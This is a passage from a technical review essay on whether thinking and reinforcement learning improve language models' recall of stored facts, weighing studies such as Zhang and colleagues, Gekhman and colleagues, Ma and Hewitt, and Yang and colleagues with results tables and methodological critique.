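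Some instruction-tuned models also write before answering when told not to. On another medical code, one of the Qwen3 models ignored the direct prompt and explained the code before choosing an option. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Inertia* that this is common. With its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote an explicit reasoning step in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Strict instructions to give only the answer worked about 40% of the time on such questions, averaged over five models, and lowered accuracy by about 15 points. The problem was smaller for multiple-choice questions. When an instruction-tuned model reasons in writing despite a direct prompt, its direct score is too high and its measured gap to the reasoning model is too small.

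Comparisons of released models are only observational evidence, and some of these pairs may be one set of weights used in two modes, as the labels "NonThink" and "Think" for Kimi-K2.5 and "NonThink" for DeepSeek-V3.1 suggest. If so, the largest gap in the table, 26.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, measures the benefit of thinking and does not show what reasoning training added.

It is also unclear how much the hierarchy matters. The benefit of the structured prompt could come from writing anything relevant before answering. The study has no condition in which the instruction-tuned model reasons freely before it answers, since even the prompt labelled chain-of-thought asks for the answer first and an explanation afterwards.

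Another problem is that the multiple-choice format lets a model answer correctly without having stored a code's meaning. Three of the four options for code 57.95 have nothing to do with the bladder, so a model that knows only what 57 stands for can eliminate them. Zhang and colleagues built a test on patent codes with wrong options from neighbouring categories, which makes elimination harder, but it has only 94 questions, so the standard error of a score near 50% is about 5 points. Most of the gaps on this test are under 12 points.

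Open-ended questions can't be answered by eliminating options. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many little-known people, places and works, Kimi-K2.5 with thinking turned off named the wrong town as the capital of Poni Province. Under the structured prompt, it first recalled that the province is in Burkina Faso and then correctly answered Gaoua. Across 5,000 PopQA questions, the structured prompt reduced the gap for the Qwen2.5 pair from 13.4 to 6.5 points. The starting gap is uncertain because two of the study's tables give different direct scores for the instruction-tuned model, 25.2% and 30.2%. With the higher score, the starting gap would have been 8.4 points.

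### Reinforcement learning on unfamiliar facts

Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which each training run started from the same model. They counted how often the subject and answer of PopQA questions appear near each other in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. For training, they chose 731 questions whose subject and answer never appear together and which Qwen3-8B got wrong three times. For testing, they chose 208 questions that the model also got wrong three times, although the subject and answer appear together more than 100 times. The training questions were about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres, and the test questions were about other relations, such as composers, parents and capitals.

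The test was designed so that the model started at 0%. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 10.1%, while supervised tuning on the same questions and their correct answers raised it to 0.96%. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 7.05% with reinforcement learning and 0.64% with supervised tuning. The training questions contained none of the test facts, so the model must have become better at producing facts it had learned earlier.

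The researchers then varied the training method for Qwen3-8B. They trained some versions only on the model's own correct responses and others with GRPO, which also made the model's worse responses less likely.

| Training method | Correct test answers, of 208 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning on supplied answers | 2 | 0.96% |
| Own correct responses, sampled once | 5 | 2.40% |
| Own correct responses, resampled for each batch | 20 | 9.62% |
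| GRPO, responses sampled once | 7 | 3.37% |
| GRPO, responses resampled each epoch | 16 | 7.69% |
| GRPO, responses resampled before each update | 21 | 10.1% |

The benefit seems to come mostly from on-policy training, of which reinforcement learning is only one form. Training on the model's own correct responses helped little when the researchers collected them once, but nearly matched full GRPO when they kept collecting new ones. Penalizing wrong answers as well added one correct answer out of 208, which is well within the margin of error.

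GRPO needs at least one success in a group to learn from a question, but a model that fails a question three times may still succeed with more attempts. A model with a 5% chance of answering correctly fails three times in a row about 86% of the time, yet succeeds at least once in a group of 16 about 56% of the time. Some rewarded answers may have been lucky guesses, especially about genres. Others may have been facts in Qwen3's training data, since the counts come from Dolma and are only a proxy for that data.

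By the same arithmetic, the model may already have produced some of the test answers occasionally, in which case training made those answers more likely and did not give the model access to facts it could not recall at all before. The model still got about nine in ten test questions wrong.

The experiment also doesn't show that the model learned to search in writing. The supervised version practised giving only the answer, while the reinforcement learning version could write up to 10,000 tokens, so the two also differed in how much they could write. The reward was 1 if any accepted answer appeared anywhere in the response, so a model could earn it by naming several candidates. That is a kind of search, but it doesn't help a user who needs a single answer.

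### Depth, internal activity and imitation

If reasoning models have learned to move through stored hierarchies, their advantage should grow with the length of the path. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving models two patent codes and asking for the closest category that contains both. They measured depth as the total number of steps from the two codes up to that category. For codes A47L 5/24 and A47L 5/30, the answer is A47L 5/22, which is one step above the first code and two above the second, so the depth is 3.

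They scored the path the model wrote as well as its final answer. The path score is the average of two numbers. One is F1, which combines the share of listed categories that are correct (precision, P) with the share of correct categories that the model listed (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The other is the length of the longest correctly ordered sequence, divided by the length of the true path. Suppose the true path is X, Y, Z and the model writes X, Z. The answer's precision is 1 and its recall is 2/3, so F1 is 0.8. The longest ordered sequence has two of the three categories, so the second measure is 0.67, and the path score is about 0.73.

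On the patent test, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.865 at depth 2 and R1 scored 0.725. R1 was ahead from depth 4 onward and led by 0.107 at depth 6. A larger test with categories from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, showed a similar but weaker trend, with R1 behind by 0.083 at depth 2 and ahead by 0.054 at depth 6. Both models' final answers on that test were too accurate to show a difference. The patent test has only 20 questions at each depth, and both tests compare a single pair of released models. R1's poor result on short paths is also unexpected if its training gave it a generally better way of searching.

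However, harder recall does not always benefit more from thinking. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to recall lists of facts, reports that in every paired comparison, thinking helped more with simple lists than with complex ones whose items have several attributes. Complex lists demand more structure as well as more facts, so this is not a direct test of depth.

Zhang and colleagues also gave each of the Qwen2.5-32B models 100 questions about medical codes and 100 statements of the answers, and recorded the network's activity at the last token in every layer. They then measured how closely each model's activity matched the base model's, on a scale where 1 means that the two activity vectors point in the same direction.

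| Version compared with base | Questions | Statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.010 |
| Reasoning | 0.950 | 0.961 | 0.011 |
| Distilled | 0.808 | 0.892 | 0.084 |

Activity changed more for questions than for statements. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model processes questions differently, while the stored facts stay much the same. However, the difference is tiny for the reasoning model and almost the same as for the instruction-tuned model. The distilled model shows by far the largest difference but recalls medical codes less well than the other two. These measurements fit the idea that post-training leaves most facts in place, but they do not identify a change that would explain better recall in reasoning models.

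The distilled model learned by imitating R1's written reasoning. It answered 37.5% of the medical-code questions correctly under the direct prompt, about the same as the instruction-tuned model's 37.9% and well below the reasoning model's 48.2%. The researchers read 40 of its wrong responses under the structured prompt. In 80% of them, the model wrote words such as "wait" without seriously reconsidering its first guess. In the rest, it moved back and forth between options before settling on a wrong one. They conclude that imitation taught the model the wording of a search without the ability to carry one out.

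The conclusion may be right, but a sample of only wrong responses cannot establish it, because a reasoning model's wrong responses might look similar. The distilled model also scored slightly higher than the instruction-tuned model on PopQA under the direct prompt (33.2% against 30.2%). Its weakness may be greater for codes than for ordinary facts.

### Why writing helps with a single fact

It is less obvious why thinking should help a model answer a question such as who was the tenth king of Nepal than why it should help with a code hierarchy, which the model can work through in steps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied such questions in Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with thinking on or off. The weights are the same in both modes, so the comparison isolates the effect of thinking, but it does not show how the models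 acquired the ability.

The tests used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a difficult set of factual questions, and 1,000 simple questions about people, places and other entities from EntityQuestions. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets and nearly doubled it in some cases, including Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. The advantage often persisted or grew as the number of attempts rose to 100, so thinking seems to reach some facts that the same model almost never produces without it.

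Breaking questions into parts does not seem to explain the gain. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and Gekhman and colleagues found no evidence that thinking helped more with the others, though there were too few of those for a precise comparison.

They proposed two explanations instead. The first is that writing more tokens gives the model extra computation. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it produces a token. Each additional token gives it another pass through those layers, and later tokens can use the results, even if the text itself is meaningless. The second is priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to produce.

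To test the effect of extra computation, they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Accuracy was lower when the sentence appeared only once. Both versions ran in thinking mode, so the difference came from the length of the text. But on SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

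One question was when the engineer Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, the model answered 2019. With thinking, it gave the correct year, 2018, although in its reasoning it only restated the question and planned a web search it could not carry out. It also answered 2018 with long filler text, but not with a single "Let me think."

These results count against the view that models search their memory in writing. With ordinary thinking, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. Meaningless text therefore produced about 77% of the single-attempt gain on SimpleQA-Verified and 87% on EntityQuestions. Part of that may come from being in thinking mode, but none of it can come from facts the model wrote down. The content of the thinking matters more when the model has many attempts, and no amount of filler matched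 real thinking across the full range of attempts.

To test priming, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each reasoning text and removed any that only repeated the question or stated an answer to it. They gave the model the remaining facts, either as extra context with thinking off or in place of its reasoning with thinking on. In both cases the facts helped considerably more than filler of similar length. On EntityQuestions, the model did as well with the facts in place of its reasoning as it did with full reasoning, and used far fewer tokens.

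With thinking off, the model answered "Jitari Malla" to the question about Nepal. With thinking on, it listed the kings and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement about the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list with thinking off, and it again answered Birendra. When they replaced the list with filler, it named the seventh king.

The experiment shows that recalling some facts can help a model recall another. This kind of recall is not out-of-context reasoning, because the first nine kings were in the context when the model produced the tenth, so it had to recall only the next name in the sequence.

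### Invented facts and lost answers

When a model writes down facts from memory, some may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a second model with web search to check the facts in Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the reasoning texts with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

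Difficult questions could produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different responses to the same question. Responses with false facts were still less likely to be correct, but the difference appears much smaller. The researchers fitted a line relating each question's success rate in responses with false facts to its success rate in responses without them. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would suggest no effect. Random error in the measured rates would also pull the slope below 1, so the harm may be smaller than these slopes suggest. Choosing only reasoning texts whose facts were all true would have raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

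Thinking can also make a model replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared Qwen3-8B's answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA with and without thinking. Thinking corrected wrong answers on 11.74% of the questions and replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 7.50%, for a net gain of 4.24 points. When asked which country administers Christmas Island, one model correctly answered Australia without thinking, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Both modes sample answers at random, so some of these changes would also occur between two runs in the same mode.

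The average benefit of thinking can be small. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 models with and without thinking on factual questions. Thinking helped 18 of them, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points, with a range from a loss of 11.0 to a gain of 17.3. Some models probably lost points because they declined to answer more often when thinking. The benefit disappeared on the hardest questions, as one would expect if thinking only helps models recall facts they already store.

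Thinking for longer also did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce false answers for most of the 14 reasoning models tested in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025). GPT-5 mini gave more false answers when it thought for longer, mainly because it tried to answer more questions. If thinking is a search, models do not seem to end it at the right point.

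### Reinforcement learning on trivia

Most reasoning models learn to reason by solving mathematics and programming problems, so they may not have learned the best way to recall facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model answered 60.1% of TriviaQA questions correctly with thinking and 45.2% when they forced its thinking block to be empty. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the score with thinking to 61.2% but did not help with mathematics.

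Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 55.1% when thinking and 41.4% with an empty thinking block, a similar difference. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained only 0.9 points from thinking. This fits the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in distilled models, but a model this small may also store too few facts for thinking to help much. Olmo still solved 71.6% of competition mathematics problems with an empty thinking block, so it was probably reasoning in its visible answer.

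Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 TriviaQA questions, rewarding only the final answer and its format. They scored the results by exact match and by a looser measure they call extracted recall, in which a separate model picks out the response's single definite answer and they check whether that answer contains an accepted one. This gives credit for a correct answer in a full sentence but not for a list of guesses.

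| Test | Exact match before | Exact match after | Extracted recall before | Extracted recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 | 63.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 6.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 7.5 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA (difficult facts) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

Training raised the TriviaQA score by 27.1 points by exact match but 9.9 by extracted recall. The training reward explains much of the difference. It gave 1 point for an exact answer and 0.5 for a response that merely contained the answer, which strongly favored brief answers. The share of responses with the right answer in the wrong form fell from 23.6% before training to 6.4% after. About 17 of the 27 points therefore come from better formatting, so extracted recall is the better measure of what the model can recall.

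By that measure, the model also improved on other tests, but much less. It gained 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA, and its 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. These small improvements give the view some support, because a general method of searching memory should transfer to new questions. But the much larger gain on TriviaQA suggests that a good part of what the model learned was specific to that kind of question.

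On-policy training again did better than training on a fixed set. When Ma and Hewitt trained the model on correct reasoning it had written beforehand, its extracted recall on TriviaQA reached 63.8%, compared with 70.0% after reinforcement learning. But the size of the gain may depend heavily on the model and the training data. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer trivia with thinking, using ordinary GRPO and a smaller, selected set of questions, its TriviaQA score rose only from 56.4% to 56.9%.

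The model's reasoning changed less than would be expected if training had taught it to search. Its average length on TriviaQA rose from 94 to 107 tokens, an increase of about one short sentence. Before training, the model wrote an average of 41 tokens when it got the answer right and 174 when it got it wrong, so longer reasoning was more often a sign of difficulty than of a successful search. Ma and Hewitt read examples and saw no consistent improvement in the reasoning.

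In many cases the trained model gave the right answer sooner. Asked who wrote "Plain Tales from the Hills", the original model first suggested Rabindranath Tagore and then settled on an invented Pakistani writer. The trained model wrote only "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." before giving its final answer. One exception was a question about a hydroelectric dam, where the trained model gave the dam's full name and placed it in Mexico early on, then went through Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before returning to Mexico. Ma and Hewitt suggest that useful reasoning for recall need not make sense to a human reader, since its purpose is only to bring out the fact. This may be true, and the filler experiments support it, but it would make the idea of a learned search much harder to test by reading what models write.

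A simple test would be to give the trained model an empty thinking block again. A score still near 45% on TriviaQA would mean that the gain depends on what the model writes before answering, while a score near 55% would mean that training improved direct recall as much as recall with thinking. Ma and Hewitt report the trained model's results only with thinking on, but Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can improve recall even when the model writes no reasoning.

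## The view that reinforcement learning makes facts easier to recall directly

To test whether reinforcement learning can improve recall without written reasoning, Yang and colleagues asked models for only a short answer, both in training and in the test. They compared D, as defined earlier, before and after training. If the models obeyed the instruction, any gain must come from direct answering.

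The researchers started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each question needed one fact and came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA or SimpleQA. During training with GRPO, a model gave five answers to each question. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the reference and scored it 1 if right and 0 if wrong. They also searched the training questions for close matches to each test question and removed test questions that asked for the same fact as a training question. On Natural Questions, this removed 310 of 3,610 test questions.

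The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly before and after training.

| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.54 → 69.89 | 54.86 → 65.85 | 49.39 → 59.94 |
| Natural Questions | 30.15 → 46.39 | 22.79 → 36.91 | 21.42 → 34.12 |
| PopQA | 23.52 → 31.44 | 21.07 → 27.48 | 16.96 → 22.27 |
| SimpleQA | 5.43 → 4.74 | 3.56 → 4.33 | 4.15 → 3.88 |

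Every score except SimpleQA rose, by about 10 points on average. Larger models gained about as much. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-72B went from 34.64% to 49.61%, while the 14B version gained 16.6 points and the 32B version gained 14.1. PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, gave nearly the same results as GRPO.

Yang and colleagues relied on the prompt to prevent reasoning, and they report neither a length cap nor the length of the answers. Reinforcement learning can bring written reasoning back into a mode meant for direct answers, as Zhu and colleagues found with Qwen3-8B. The risk is probably smaller here because none of the three main models has a thinking mode. Prompting the models to reason step by step before reinforcement learning also helped less than the training did, for every model on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, so ordinary step-by-step reasoning in the answers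 would not explain the whole gain.

### How a rarely sampled answer becomes the top answer

Yang and colleagues argue that training moves probability among answers the model could already give. Suppose a model asked to name a film's director gives one wrong name 40% of the time, the right name 10% of the time, and each of many other names less often. Its most likely answer is wrong, and a majority vote over more samples only makes that wrong name win more reliably. But the right name appears at least once in 32 samples about 97% of the time (1 − 0.9^32).

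This fits the results of majority voting on the untrained models. Voting over 32 answers barely improved accuracy, and varying the number of votes from 8 to 64 made no real difference.

GRPO can learn from the rare correct answers that voting discards. In the example, about 41% of groups of five contain at least one correct answer (1 − 0.9^5). Repeated training on such groups raises the probability of the right name and lowers that of the wrong one until the right name is more likely.

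That explains how a model improves on its training questions, but not how it improves on test questions about other facts. Yang and colleagues infer that training also strengthened recall broadly, though they did not check for this inside the networks.

Their main evidence comes from test questions the models got wrong before reinforcement learning. For each question, they sampled 128 answers from the model before this training, counted how many were right, and checked whether the trained model's top answer was right. On Natural Questions, the trained models correctly answered 6% to 13% of the questions whose right answer had never appeared in the 128 samples. That share was about 52% when the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84% when it had appeared at least 65 times.

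Facts that a model already gave often in its samples were therefore much more likely to become its top answer. However, some repairs in the highest group may involve little recall. If more than half of a model's samples were already right, its top answer may have been wrong only because of an unlucky choice of words. The repair rates also leave out questions that went from right to wrong.

A right answer that never appears in 128 samples can still have some probability. An answer with a 2.3% chance per sample is absent from all 128 about 5% of the time. The repairs in the lowest group could therefore have happened without the model learning new facts, though some may be lucky guesses.

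The pass@k results are similar. On Natural Questions, the trained models scored as high with one or two samples as the untrained models did with 16 or 32, and the gap narrowed substantially by 256 samples. The untrained models could therefore already recall most of the facts that training brought out, given enough attempts.

The comparison at small k probably overstates the change in recall, because a base model scores lower on random samples than on its top answer. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports an example from a counting task with written reasoning, where the base model's top answer was right 67.3% of the time but its random samples only 42.5%. One training run rewarded the model only for stating a final answer, whether or not it was right. Sampled accuracy rose to 60.3%, while top-answer accuracy fell to 63.7%. Yang and colleagues have no such control, so their top-answer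 scores are better evidence than their scores for one or two samples.

### Why the hardest questions help most

Yang and colleagues tested whether a model learns most from questions it sometimes gets right. They grouped the training questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions by how often the untrained model answered them correctly in 128 samples, then trained separate models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

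| Right answers in 128 samples | Share of the full gain recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |
| 0 and 3 to 64 combined | 100% |

Training on just the group with no right answers, about 18% of the training questions, produced 83% of the gain from the full training set. The shares for the three separate groups add up to 184%, so the model could learn much of the same thing from more than one group. The 83% therefore doesn't measure how much of the gain those questions supplied in ordinary training.

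Repetition helps explain the result. With five answers per question and eight passes through the data, each question gets 40 attempts. If the model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it has about a 28% chance of missing it in all 128 initial samples and about a 33% chance of getting it right at least once in 40 training attempts. A single success gets a large advantage, which makes the next success more likely. Training on other questions may also raise the right answer's probability before it first appears. In the study, the average reward on these questions began near zero and rose steadily.

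The model learns less from easy questions because it often gets every answer in a group right, and such a group provides no training signal under GRPO. If the model answers correctly 90% of the time, this happens in about 59% of groups.

Yang and colleagues attribute the failure on SimpleQA to rewards that were too rare. This explanation seems incomplete, because training worked well on the hardest questions from the other two sets, where rewards were also extremely rare at the start. The models may not have stored most of the facts needed to answer SimpleQA questions.

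### Could the models have learned a style of answering?

Some of the gain could come from better phrasing, as it did in Ma and Hewitt's exact-match scores. Yang and colleagues compared their grader's judgments with human judgments on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The grader never accepted an answer that people rejected, and Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had not learned to exploit the grader.

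But the grader also rejected some correct answers, 11 before the model was trained and 5 after. People judged 56 of the earlier answers and 64 of the later ones correct, a rise of 8 points, while the grader accepted 45 and 59, a rise of 14. The researchers suggest that trained models give more definite answers, which are easier to grade.

The sample covers Llama and Qwen on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the average reported gain is 11.5 points. If the grader's error rates in the sample held for the full test, the true gain would be about 6 points. This rough estimate is based on few answers, but it suggests that a substantial part of the measured gain could come from clearer answers.

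Results from other training methods also help estimate the effect of style. Yang and colleagues used the reference answers for supervised tuning. For direct preference optimization, they paired each reference answer with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In filtered tuning (rejection-sampling fine-tuning), the model samples answers and trains on the ones the grader accepts. The table gives the average gain in points across the three models.

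| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 1.3 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| Direct preference optimization | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Filtered tuning | 3.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| GRPO | 9.3 | 14.4 | 6.5 |

On PopQA, supervised tuning produced about 80% of GRPO's gain, so reinforcement learning had little advantage there. On Natural Questions, supervised tuning produced about 10% of GRPO's gain. If GRPO had only taught the models the style of the reference answers, supervised tuning should have done much better, since it trains on those answers directly.

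However, supervised tuning can also damage recall, so it is not a clean control for style. Ye and colleagues found this when training models on unfamiliar facts. Ma and Hewitt also tried supervised tuning on TriviaQA answers without real reasoning. At best, GPT-OSS-20B then gave 26.3% of the answers, compared with 45.2% for the model without this tuning and with an empty thinking block, though the two measures differed slightly. Such a loss could hide a benefit from learning the right style.

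Filtered tuning trains only on answers the model can already produce and still teaches phrasing that the grader accepts, but it achieved about a third of GRPO's gain on Natural Questions. This counts against a purely stylistic explanation, as does a result from training with a different reward. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches with the reference, which should teach the reference's wording most strongly, the models gained 1.4 to 3.7 points on Natural Questions.

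Models trained on one of TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA also improved on the other two, even after the researchers removed facts that the datasets shared. The models therefore probably learned more than the conventions of one set of questions. They may still have learned a general habit of giving answers that are easy to grade, because the prompt and the grader stayed the same.

Removing shared facts also left shared answers in place. For example, a test question about who wrote the Harry Potter series could remain even if a training question asked who created Hermione Granger. Training might make the model more likely to answer "J.K. Rowling" in general, which would make some test questions easier without improving recall of the particular fact. Yang and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

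### Could the models have become more willing to guess?

A right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing, because declining to answer earns no more than a wrong answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with some of the same models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, another set of factual questions, and tested it on Natural Questions without documents.

| Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
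|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.9 | 49.2 | 6.9 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 47.4 | 52.6 | 0.0 |
| Reward that treats declining as neutral | 43.8 | 30.9 | 25.3 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped declining to answer, and its shares of right and wrong answers rose by almost equal amounts. The other reward gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. It left the share of right answers unchanged and greatly reduced the share of wrong ones.

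Guessing probably explains only a small part of the gain that Yang and colleagues report. If their Llama model also declined about 7% of the questions before training, answering all of those correctly would have added only 7 points, whereas training added 16. They do not report how often the model declined, and their prompt may have led to a different rate.

Another problem is that the untrained Llama model answered 43.9% of Natural Questions correctly in the study by Wei and colleagues, but only 30.15% in the one by Yang and colleagues. Wei and colleagues used a different grader and seem to have let their models reason, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, their untrained model came within 3 points of Yang and colleagues' trained model. The size of the gain that Yang and colleagues report may therefore depend heavily on how much their prompt and grader lowered the untrained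 model's score.

Together, the controls make it likely that direct recall improved, especially on Natural Questions, but by less than the headline figures. Scoring the existing answers with several graders and reporting refusals separately would give a better estimate of the improvement.

### Fresh samples or feedback on wrong answers

Researchers also disagree about which part of reinforcement learning produces the gain. Yang and colleagues conclude that negative feedback on wrong answers matters, because GRPO did much better than filtered tuning, which lacks it. Zhang and colleagues found that filtered tuning nearly matched GRPO, and they credit repeated sampling from the current model instead.

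For filtered tuning, Yang and colleagues drew new answers once per pass through the training questions, for at most 15 passes, and kept one right answer per question. For GRPO, they drew new answers for every batch of 128, or about 625 times with 10,000 training questions. Zhang and colleagues drew new answers for every batch in both methods. Yang and colleagues' weaker result for filtered tuning could therefore come partly from older answers, not only from the lack of negative feedback.

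Chaudhry's experiment has the same ambiguity. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a true base model, to solve problems such as counting the numbers in a range that pass several filters. GRPO raised accuracy from 67.3% to 77.8%. Fine-tuning on filtered answers sampled once from the base model gave 66.9%, and three rounds with new samples raised this to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap between one round and GRPO. Chaudhry notes that the rest of the gap combines the effects of several differences, including GRPO's negative feedback, its higher learning rate and its 300 refreshes of the samples instead of 3.

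| | Yang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Chaudhry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Single facts | Single facts | Counting problems |
| Written reasoning | Prompt forbids it | Up to 10,000 tokens | Up to 4,352 tokens |
| Starting model | Three instruction-tuned models | Instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Training questions | 5,000 or 10,000 | 731 | 73 |
| Test questions | 3,300 to 10,802 | 208 | 300 |
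| Reward | Grader accepts the answer | Accepted answer appears anywhere | Exact number |
| New samples in filtered tuning | At most 15 rounds | Every batch | 3 rounds |
| Share of GRPO's gain from filtered tuning | 34% to 68% | 95% | 27% |

The last row shows each gain relative to the untrained model and excludes SimpleQA. Filtered tuning did best where the researchers refreshed the samples most often. This is only suggestive, because the studies differ in many other ways. But Chaudhry cites earlier work in which filtered tuning with new samples at every iteration came close to GRPO.

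The two studies' results on facts may conflict less than their conclusions do. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for GRPO's advantage over filtered tuning runs from −3.85 to 4.81 points. Their questions came from PopQA, a dataset on which Yang and colleagues found that filtered tuning achieved 68% of GRPO's gain. If filtered tuning had achieved the same share of GRPO's 10.1-point gain in Zhang and colleagues' study, GRPO would have led by about 3.2 points, which is well within the interval. Their experiment used only 208 test questions, so it could easily have missed a useful contribution from negative feedback.

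Penalizing wrong answers could plausibly help too, by spreading a wrong answer's probability over the alternatives according to how much the model already favors each. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives this explanation for its results on reasoning tasks. Reinforcing only right answers improved pass@1 but hurt pass@k when k was large, while penalizing only wrong answers improved results across the range of k.

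In the film director example, the wrong name has a probability of 40% and the right name 10%. If training lowers the wrong name to 10% and raises every other answer by the same factor, the right name rises to 15% (0.10 × 0.90/0.60). It can become the top answer even though training never rewarded it. This would not help if another wrong name had started out more likely than the right one. Nobody has yet tested penalties alone on direct factual recall.

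Fresh samples may also protect what the model already knows. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared methods with and without on-policy data and with and without negative examples, and found that on-policy data explained why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) similarly found that REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that does not compare answers within a group, caused as little forgetting as GRPO but less improvement on the target task. Fresh samples could therefore limit the damage to stored facts while feedback on wrong answers increases the gain. Yang and colleagues could test this on recall by rerunning filtered tuning with new samples for every batch and comparing it with GRPO on their much larger test sets.

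### From trivia training to reasoning models

Yang and colleagues trained their models specifically to recall facts, whereas most reasoning models learn from mathematics and programming problems. Their experiments show that reinforcement learning can improve direct recall, but not whether it has done so in released reasoning models. Testing that would require comparing a model's direct answers before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

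Each of their questions also needs only one fact. Ma and Hewitt provide a little evidence on questions that need more. After reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, GPT-OSS-20B improved from 71.5% to 74.5% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that usually require several facts. But the model could write out its reasoning, so it may have improved by recalling each fact more reliably and then combining the facts as text.

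## The view that pretraining sets the limit

The models that Yang and colleagues trained mostly learned to give answers they had already given occasionally. According to the third view, post-training can do no more than this, because pretraining determines which facts a model stores in a usable form and what it can do with them. If so, reinforcement learning cannot repair a badly stored fact, and it cannot teach a model to combine facts without writing out the steps unless pretraining prepared the model to do so.

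Most developers don't publish their pretraining text, so outsiders cannot tell how often a fact appeared in it, or in what wording. The main evidence for this view therefore comes from small models that researchers trained from scratch on invented facts.

### Facts a model can recite but not use

In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people. Each had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. The values were random, except that the employer determined the place of work. Each person had a six-sentence biography stating these facts, which always started with their name and birth date.

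The researchers pretrained a 124-million-parameter model on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the same kinds of question about the other half.

When each person had only one biography, the model learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. That average overstates how well it did on most of the facts. It scored 33% on birth dates, which always came right after the name, and always answering New York would score 13.7% on places of work. If the model also scored 13.7% there, it averaged only about 3% on the other four facts. A 682-million-parameter model that read the biographies 1,350 times also failed, whether the researchers tuned all its weights or used LoRA.

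Changing the pretraining text made a large difference.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One wording, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled five times | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

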